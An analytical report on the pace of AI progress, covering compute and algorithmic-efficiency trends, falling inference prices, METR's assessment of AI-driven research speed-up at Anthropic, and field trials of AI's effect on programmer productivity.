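Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026. If better methods also make each operation three times as effective every year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If compute only doubled each year while methods improved at the same rate, effective compute would grow sixfold a year.

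The effect on capability would be proportionally smaller than the drop from 15 to 6. Capability indices have risen in roughly straight lines while effective compute grew exponentially, so capability seems to follow the logarithm of effective compute. The logarithm of 15 is 1.18 and that of 6 is 0.78, so the pace of capability gains would fall by about a third. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress.

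| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective compute if compute grows 5x | If compute grows 2x | Fall in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5x | 2x | 57% |
| 3x | 15x | 6x | 34% |
| 6x | 30x | 12x | 27% |
| 16x | 80x | 32x | 21% |
| 60x | 300x | 120x | 16% |

A slowdown in compute matters less when better methods contribute more to progress. Published estimates of that contribution range from 3x to 60x.

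### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how much capability has risen, subtract the expected contribution of extra compute, and credit the remainder to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists can't trace to extra labour or capital. Any error in estimating the effect of compute also ends up in the remainder.

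The estimate of about 3x comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models released since 2012. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind Epoch's capability index, compared models' capability scores with their training compute and arrived at about 6x. An analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, looked at how little training compute later models needed to match an earlier capability level and arrived at 16x to 60x.

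These figures differ partly because they cover different kinds of improvement in methods. Loss in text prediction mostly reflects pretraining, while capability scores also reflect reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A small model trained on a large model's answers may also score well after very little training of its own, and the calculation leaves out the large model's compute. Matching older frontier models can therefore take much less compute than improving on the best current ones, so the highest estimates probably overstate how fast the best models would improve with a fixed amount of compute.

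Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a future in which AI does a growing share of AI research while the supply of chips and human researchers stays fixed. In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI becomes able to do new research tasks quickly enough and each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the amount of automated research that the same chips can do. His central estimate is that each doubling of effort produces 1.07 doublings in that amount, barely above the threshold of one, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

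Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations. That share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The 49% therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about efficiency growth. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which could be another bottleneck.

### Methods that need large budgets

The accounting so far assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate if compute growth slowed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons to doubt this. The researchers took a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes cut compute by less than a factor of two. All of them together,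 including the switch from the older LSTM network, cut it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

Even after they added estimates from other work for better data and other improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain was under 100-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found about 22,000-fold.

Most of the gap seems to come from methods that help more as budgets grow. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower loss that took more compute to reach. They extrapolated that, at 2023 budgets, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training text multiplied that by 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic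 scale. Including smaller improvements, the total was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

A simple formula in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how this can mislead the accounting. In an extreme case,

C = min(A, T) × T

where *C* is capability, *A* the quality of the available methods and *T* training compute. Suppose a developer has methods of quality 100 but only 10 units of compute. Its capability is 10 × 10 = 100, and still better methods would add nothing. If it doubles its compute to 20, capability rises to 400. Someone using the ordinary formula, C = A × T, would conclude that methods had become twice as good, when nobody had improved them at all.

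The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each token. The series gains about 63% in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at twofold.

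*Algorithmic progress in language models* provides some contrary evidence. It tested whether better methods had steepened the scaling curves and found a negligible effect. But newer methods and bigger budgets arrived together in historical models, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. The controlled experiments avoid that problem, although they used networks of at most 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. Those figures also don't cover reasoning models, which came later.

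If most gains depend on scale, slower compute growth would also slow the gains from better methods. In the extreme formula, cutting compute growth from fivefold to twofold lowers the pace of progress by 57%, the same percentage drop as if methods weren't improving at all.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Whether AI is getting cheaper depends on what the measure holds constant. In the invented figures below, three models take the same test.

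| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens used | Cost of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, year 0 | $10 | 1 million | $10 | 50% |
| Small model, year 1 | $1 | 2 million | $2 | 50% |
| Best model, year 1 | $10 | 5 million | $50 | 80% |

The price per token of a model that scores 50% has fallen tenfold, but the cost of reaching that score has fallen only fivefold because the small model uses more tokens to reason. Running the best available model costs five times as much as before.

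Epoch AI found that the price per token of models that match GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across different tests and target scores, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also counted the tokens each model used and multiplied them by the lowest available prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and stronger competition. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, which leaves sellers little room for profit, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a fall of about threefold a year. This figure is for efficiency in running models, so its closeness to the threefold estimate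 for training may be a coincidence. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a given performance level has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023.

*The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same months. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of the test constant. Higher spending explained much less of the improvement in mathematics and programming.

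These studies follow the cheapest or the best models, while *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the wider market for text and code models from January 2025 to July 2026. The posted prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year, but the price per token at constant capability, which Zhu estimated by regression, fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). New models were priced close to the old ones but could do more. Half of the fall at constant capability came in two months, and there was no clear fall from January to July 2026.

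Zhu's estimate is sensitive to the capability scale. Removing six benchmarks that showed signs of having leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated fall to about 30% a year.

For a business, the price of a completed task matters more than the price of a token. Zhu also tried to estimate the price per task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The results ranged from what looked like a clear rise to what looked like a clear fall, and every margin of error included no change. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn an earlier per-task result, so it is unknown whether the price per task is rising or falling.

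Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provides better evidence on long tasks. It recalculated time horizons after excluding models that cost more than a set fraction of what a person would charge. The doubling time stayed at around three months even under the strictest limits. This counts against Ord's view that recent gains came largely from spending more each time a model is used. The evidence isn't conclusive, because models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make long tasks look more affordable than they are.

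### Can the inputs keep growing?

Training compute is growing about fivefold a year, mostly because developers are spending more. Epoch's dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rising 1.49-fold, which multiply to about 5.2-fold. To sustain this growth, developers would have to keep more than tripling their budgets every year, and whether they can depends on their revenue and investors.

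AI companies have so far kept increasing their spending on compute. Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The world's supply of AI compute is growing more slowly. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Capital spending suggests a similar growth rate. Bogaart and colleagues report spending of $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before. If that rate continued for a year, spending would grow about 1.5-fold, and the computing power it buys would grow about 2.3-fold because chips are also improving.

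Leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total only if they take a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If they started with a quarter and their compute grew fivefold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it within two years. In practice they would reach the limit sooner, because other companies also want chips. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so making the total grow faster would require dramatic economic changes.

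Electricity and construction look less restrictive for the next few years. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power capacity, roughly enough for a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. Epoch expects current trends to continue through 2030. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and now equals that of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch projects that Meta's Hyperion site will reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site is larger by then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 11 months.

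A shortage of memory chips could hold back the use of AI even if processors were plentiful, because a chip running a model spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory. Epoch's index of inference capacity includes memory and the connections between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured only by arithmetic operations grew 2.6-fold.

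Demand appears to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce. As Bogaart and colleagues summarise it, supply is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold, although the two are hard to compare directly.

A shortage should raise the price of compute, and Todd suggests watching that price for signs of acceleration. The cost of renting AI chips had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but soon after Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, he noted that it had risen 30% in four months. He reasons that companies will pay more for a chip as the AI it runs does more valuable work. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour and could run roughly ten AI workers at GPT-5's level. Todd thinks that if AI could fully replace a remote office worker, the price of compute could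 move towards a typical American office wage of about $50 an hour.

He also acknowledged that the rise might be temporary. Later data show a fall, but in the price of tokens rather than chip rents. Fortune (2026) reported in September that American businesses using the spending platform Ramp were paying 68 cents per million tokens, down from $1.15 in March. Some of them had switched to cheaper models, as the frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% to 45% in about a month. Better software and hardware also let a chip produce more tokens per hour, so tokens can become cheaper while rents rise. The Ramp figures don't refute Todd, but they show that any scarcity in the spring didn't keep pushing up what businesses pay per token.

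### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate what would happen to METR's time horizons if compute growth slowed. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute and that better methods come from experiments, which themselves need compute. Growth on a logarithmic scale then follows

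growth in horizon = s × (growth in training compute + k × growth in experimental compute)

Here *s* is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and *k* is how strongly methods respond to experiments. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth of the horizon. Progress in methods does not offset the slower growth in compute, because it slows down as well.

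To check the first assumption, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods were nearly the same. Horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, with a similar slope in both families. The line flattened somewhat at the top, but less after they corrected for some models having too little training text for their size. They consider this consistent with their theory but not decisive.

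They then used OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, models would reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. The delay is longer for an 80% success rate, at seven years, because models reach higher reliability later on any trend and more of the progress towards it would have to happen after the slowdown.

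METR's researchers expected a milder effect. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of horizons "somewhat" and that more work on algorithms would partly compensate. The model that Whitfill and colleagues use assumes that AI researchers can't speed up progress without more compute, so it can't show how much automation would help.

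Events since the paper was published have also weakened its central assumption, that horizon growth is strictly proportional to compute growth. The horizon's doubling time has shortened from seven months to about 3.6. If the assumption held, compute would now have to be growing about 23-fold a year, but Epoch still estimates that training compute is growing fivefold. Something besides compute must have contributed, which fits METR's finding that faster compute growth did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. The forecast's dates are therefore probably too late, but slower compute growth could still slow progress from its current, higher rate.

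The table starts from today's doubling time and gives two versions of that slowdown. In the first, methods keep improving threefold a year. In the second, their improvement slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time if methods keep improving 3x | Doubling time if methods slow with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
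| 2.5x | 4.8 months | 6.3 months |
| 2x | 5.4 months | 8.4 months |

If leading developers could expand their compute only as fast as the world's chip supply, which grows 2.5-fold a year, the horizon would double about every five to six months. The slower end of that range would cancel most of the speed-up since 2024.

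## Measurements inside AI companies

Methods might stop depending on extra compute if AI systems did more of the research. Public data are a poor guide to whether this is happening, because developers do much of their research with models they haven't released. The best outside evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR thought beforehand that a large speed-up would be surprising. Returns to research diminish and progress depends on compute, so a company would probably need a remarkable increase in its other inputs to achieve one.

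### What METR saw

METR's staff carried out the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used in many kinds of training, and records of how much more efficient pretraining and RL had become. They also saw headcounts, code counts, internal surveys and figures for spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics.

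Three of the unreleased models were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that they finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

In exchange for this access, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact anything in the report that wasn't already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and most of the evidence it found most informative is missing from the public version. METR could still disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

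thezvi takes this to mean that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can't tell whether it would persuade them.

METR does not accept payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Anthropic invited the assessment while preparing to sell shares to the public. Such a company might want investors to hear that its research is getting faster, but it also has reasons to avoid alarming regulators, so it is hard to say which way its interests would bias the evidence.

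Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The team disagreed somewhat, and the estimate doesn't cover vaguer work.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He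 promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

### How the speed-up is calculated

The most precise figure METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the index at 1.9 times their earlier annual rate. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is wide because a year contains few models.

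A ratio above 1 can come from steadily faster progress or from a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic revealed in April 2026, scored about 5.8 points above the old trend line, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored only about 1.0 above it. If the old line rose by 15 points a year, as Epoch's public index did, it would have risen by 7.5 points in the six months from October to April. A model 5.8 points above the line would have gained 13.3 points, or 1.8 times as much, and a model 1.0 above it would have gained 8.5 points, or 1.1 times as much. The AECI contains different tasks from Epoch's index, so its real slope may differ.

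So the answer in April depended on which model one counted. Mythos could have been a fluke, or a one-off gain from a larger training run, with progress then continuing at the old rate. In that case, the ratio would jump and then fall over the following months. If progress had sped up, the gap would keep widening. The table continues the example, with each ratio calculated from the average pace since October 2025.

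| Months since October 2025 | Ratio after a one-off jump of 5.8 points | Gap above the old line needed for a ratio of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 | 6.8 points |
| 9 | 1.5 | 10.1 points |
| 12 | 1.4 | 13.5 points |

Models from the summer and autumn are therefore much more informative than Mythos, and Anthropic had not released many of its models from that period. The system card (the technical document published with a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public can't use. If Mythos had been a one-off jump, adding later models should have lowered the estimate.

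The evidence against a one-off jump isn't overwhelming, though. At the bottom of METR's interval, a ratio of 1.5, the gap in the example would need to be only 7.5 points after a year, not much larger than the gap Mythos had already opened.

The public record also looks weaker because it mostly concerns the best model from any company. Epoch's index showed no further acceleration up to September 2026, but Anthropic could have doubled its pace without changing that trend if it had started behind its competitors and was catching up. METR lists reasons to think Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, and a low baseline would exaggerate the ratio. For example, if the old rate should have been 20% higher, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR studied only one company, so its result can't show whether OpenAI or Google has sped up too.

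Most tasks in the index are ones that a program or a language model can grade. RL works best on such tasks, so the index could rise faster even if models' judgement improved no faster than before. Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. But METR also notes that the AECI has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world impact, and that some growth rates had risen further shortly before its assessment.

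### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, then judged that AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration by October. Infobae gives METR's estimate as about 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty.

If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI assistance accounts for 80% of the added speed, the company would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. If the speed-up is only 1.3-fold, the pace without AI would be almost unchanged, at 1.06 times the old rate. If it is threefold, that pace would be 1.4 times the old rate, so other factors would also have sped up the work considerably.

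METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. This makes the attribution harder to test, because improvements in training methods and AI assistants could have arrived within months of each other, and the index would show only their combined effect. METR had interviews, records of who had contributed what, and much other evidence that Anthropic redacted. But no experiment tested what would have happened without AI, so the 80% is still an estimate.

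The interviews suggest that AI was mostly helping human researchers rather than running projects alone, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose what to pursue.

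METR's result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. thezvi recalls that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Six weeks before the report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already given a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The estimates all come from inside one company and probably share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if separate groups had measured separate things.

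### Anthropic's estimate in August

Anthropic had addressed the same question in its Risk Report of 14 August, which covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but did not yet believe the pace had doubled. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes that rating as noticeably less confident than the previous one and points out that the company's best task-based tests had become saturated.

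*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), by the consultant Markus Brinsa, reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in the unredacted version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

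METR seems right about this. In its own assessment, any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 would be unsurprising, so nobody can measure the speed-up well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The distinction mattered because a large acceleration is a warning sign under Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, went further in November, writing that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

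METR had been more critical in the spring, when it concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration well before AI could do all of the research. By October, most of METR's staff on the project believed that something like this had happened.

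### Staff polls and counts of automated work

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR's twofold estimate. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

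The claims have grown quickly. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reported that 132 Anthropic engineers, surveyed in August 2025, said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks. That November, heavy users at the company reported a median speed-up of twofold and a mean above threefold. A LessWrong thread started by the user wunan quotes those figures but also gives a reason to doubt all such reports, which is that people in an earlier METR trial tended to overestimate how much AI helped them.

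METR regards the 12x polls as very weak evidence. Staff answered them with little effort, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Suppose AI made 55% of research work 12 times as fast and left the rest, perhaps including waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 45 days for the unchanged part and about 5 for the rest, or about 50 days in all. So a 12x poll result and a 2x company-wide speed-up could both be accurate if staff were thinking of the tasks they use AI for.

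Technical workers outside the AI companies report smaller effects. METR's *Featured Research* describes an early 2026 survey in which 349 of them reported a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR is sceptical even of that. Some difference is likely because Anthropic's staff have better models and more practice, but a Slack poll is weak evidence for a sixfold gap between the two groups.

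Although the amount of code written by AI is easier to count, it is harder to interpret. The Anthropic Institute reports that Claude writes over 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into production. That figure alone does not show that work has sped up. If engineers used to write 100 lines a day and now ask Claude for 80 of them, but spend as long checking those lines as they once spent typing them, they still produce 100 lines a day.

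Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to measure responsibility instead of volume, which brings it closer to measuring who does the research. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, and each rating depends on what counts as leading a task.

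Any extrapolation of the index also depends on the curve chosen. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-curve through the same two points passes 95% around March 2027. Exponential growth would have taken the index to 100% by November 2026, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that most of the speed-up in October still came from AI assisting people. Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. These curves are consistent with his dates, but also with considerably earlier or later ones.

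### From eight times the code to faster research

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that such counts are more informative than they seem, and uses this one to estimate the change in a researcher's total effective output (Kwa 2026). Assuming that each line is as good and as concise as a line from before 2025, he finds that several standard economic models all give a speed-up of more than twofold from coding agents alone. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. He also notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

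A simple model of this kind shows where such a number comes from. Suppose research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results:

research output = code^a × other work^(1−a)

Here *a* is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before it became faster. Under this formula, they get the most done if they keep the same split afterwards. The amount of other work then stays constant, and eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^a. If coding took half their time, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

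A much stricter assumption is that each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work. A reader of Kwa's post on LessWrong points out that a researcher who had spent half the day on other work could then at most double the amount of code, even if coding became instant, because the time for other work could only double. Code output actually rose eightfold, so other work can't limit it this strictly unless much of the extra code is worth little. For a researcher who used to spend half the time coding, models with assumptions between these two cases give speed-ups between 2 and 2.8.

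The assumption about the code is the weakest part of the argument. Coding agents may write longer programs for the same job, and code that once wasn't worth writing becomes worthwhile when it takes almost no effort. Another commenter on the post says easier coding lets people test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before. In that case, most of the additional code is for ideas that fail. The table shows how the speed-up under the simple formula depends on how much of the code is equivalent to the old kind.

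| Share of time once spent coding | 8x as much useful code | 4x | 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.8x | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| One third | 2.0x | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| One quarter | 1.7x | 1.4x | 1.2x |

If half of the code adds nothing and coding took a third of researchers' time, the speed-up is only 1.6-fold. Kwa's conclusion that output has more than doubled therefore depends on fairly generous assumptions about both. But the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with the rest of a researcher's work, so the true figure could be higher.

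Researchers who produce twice as much don't necessarily improve models twice as fast, either. They still need compute for experiments, and they may already have tried the best ideas. If AI was responsible for 80% of a doubling in pace, it multiplied the rate of progress by about 1.7 or 1.8, depending on whether one counts AI's contribution after or before the other causes. A 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output would be compatible with that if a shortage of compute or good ideas kept progress from speeding up as much as output did. So Kwa's estimate fits METR's finding reasonably well, but is too flexible to confirm it.

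### Does the speed-up feed itself?

A company that develops models twice as fast will also get better AI research assistants sooner, and these could speed it up again. Each further improvement is harder to find than the last, so this feedback loop will keep accelerating progress only if better assistants speed up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty.

Suppose a company now progresses twice as fast as it used to, and the two effects together change its speed by some percentage with each further "old year" of progress (the amount it used to make in a year).

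| Change in speed per old year of progress | Progress in the next year | Progress in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% slower | 1.7 old years | 1.2 old years |
| No change | 2.0 old years | 2.0 old years |
| 25% faster | 2.6 old years | 7.3 old years |

All three companies would report the same twofold speed-up today, so we can't tell from METR's central finding which row Anthropic is in. The rows differ enormously. In the last one, the formula gives infinite progress after about two and a quarter years, though in reality something the formula leaves out would prevent that. Tadepalli's simulations of automated research were inconclusive for much the same reason.

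METR found no significant bottleneck in methods, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and it did not observe strong diminishing returns. It sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But METR isn't confident in this assessment, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the assessment.

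The finding about compute is more secure, and it weakens a premise of several earlier arguments. If compute had been the only thing holding Anthropic back throughout, as in the extreme formula from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, its progress couldn't have sped up while its compute grew no faster than before. The finding also counts against Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that AI researchers couldn't speed up progress without more compute. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, because faster research would more quickly use up the promising ideas that existing chips can test.

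Ramez Naam was sceptical of a strong loop for a different reason. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September 2026, he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's October figures are harder to describe that way, because the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March. METR's report weakens the broader premise that an acceleration would already be visible if it existed, because the clearest signs were in models that only Anthropic could use. The report does much less to answer Naam's other argument, that tidy benchmark tasks overstate what models can do reliably at work, because METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. A loop that runs without people would also need models that can decide which research is worth doing.

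Revenue creates a slower feedback loop because, as Todd points out, more capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. By his figures, the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total. The loop also depends on customers still finding more capable models worth paying for.

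Similar measurements could distinguish between the rows of the table within a year. A ratio still near two in late 2027, measured against the rate before October 2025, would suggest that harder research was cancelling out the help from better assistants. A ratio of three or four, without faster growth in compute, would be strong evidence that the loop was getting stronger. The measurements would have to include Anthropic's unreleased models again and use tasks that the best of them hadn't saturated. Other companies would have to allow the same access before anyone could draw conclusions about the industry.

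## Experiments and field studies of AI at work

METR's estimate for Anthropic covers how fast one company improves its models. Most employers care more about whether people who use those models get more done. Field studies can measure that, but they take months to run, so they usually involve models that developers have since replaced.

### METR's two trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI tools made 16 experienced programmers faster at their usual work. The programmers had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

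The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The programmers defined each task before the coin flip, so writing longer code or splitting one job into several couldn't make the results look better for AI. But the setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had very high standards, the programmers already knew them well, and fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI slows down other programmers, or that later models would slow down the ones they studied. The more lasting finding is that people misjudged whether AI had sped up or slowed down work they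 had just done.

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted over 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). The change among the returning programmers suggests that the tools had improved, but both results are also consistent with AI having no effect.

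The bigger problem is that between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose AI saves a programmer no time on seven of ten equally long tasks and 80% of the time on the other three. AI would then save 24% overall, but if the programmer holds back those three tasks, the trial will show no saving.

Other programmers declined to take part. METR attributes this mainly to higher expectations of AI, though it had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their reported times hard to interpret. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than it measured, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. Such trials become harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

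### More code, slightly more software

Larger studies follow people who decide for themselves when to start using AI, rather than assigning it at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use, so its gains are probably larger than most companies would get.

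It reached the target in the tenth month. By April 2026, each active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. That ratio includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold increase in output.

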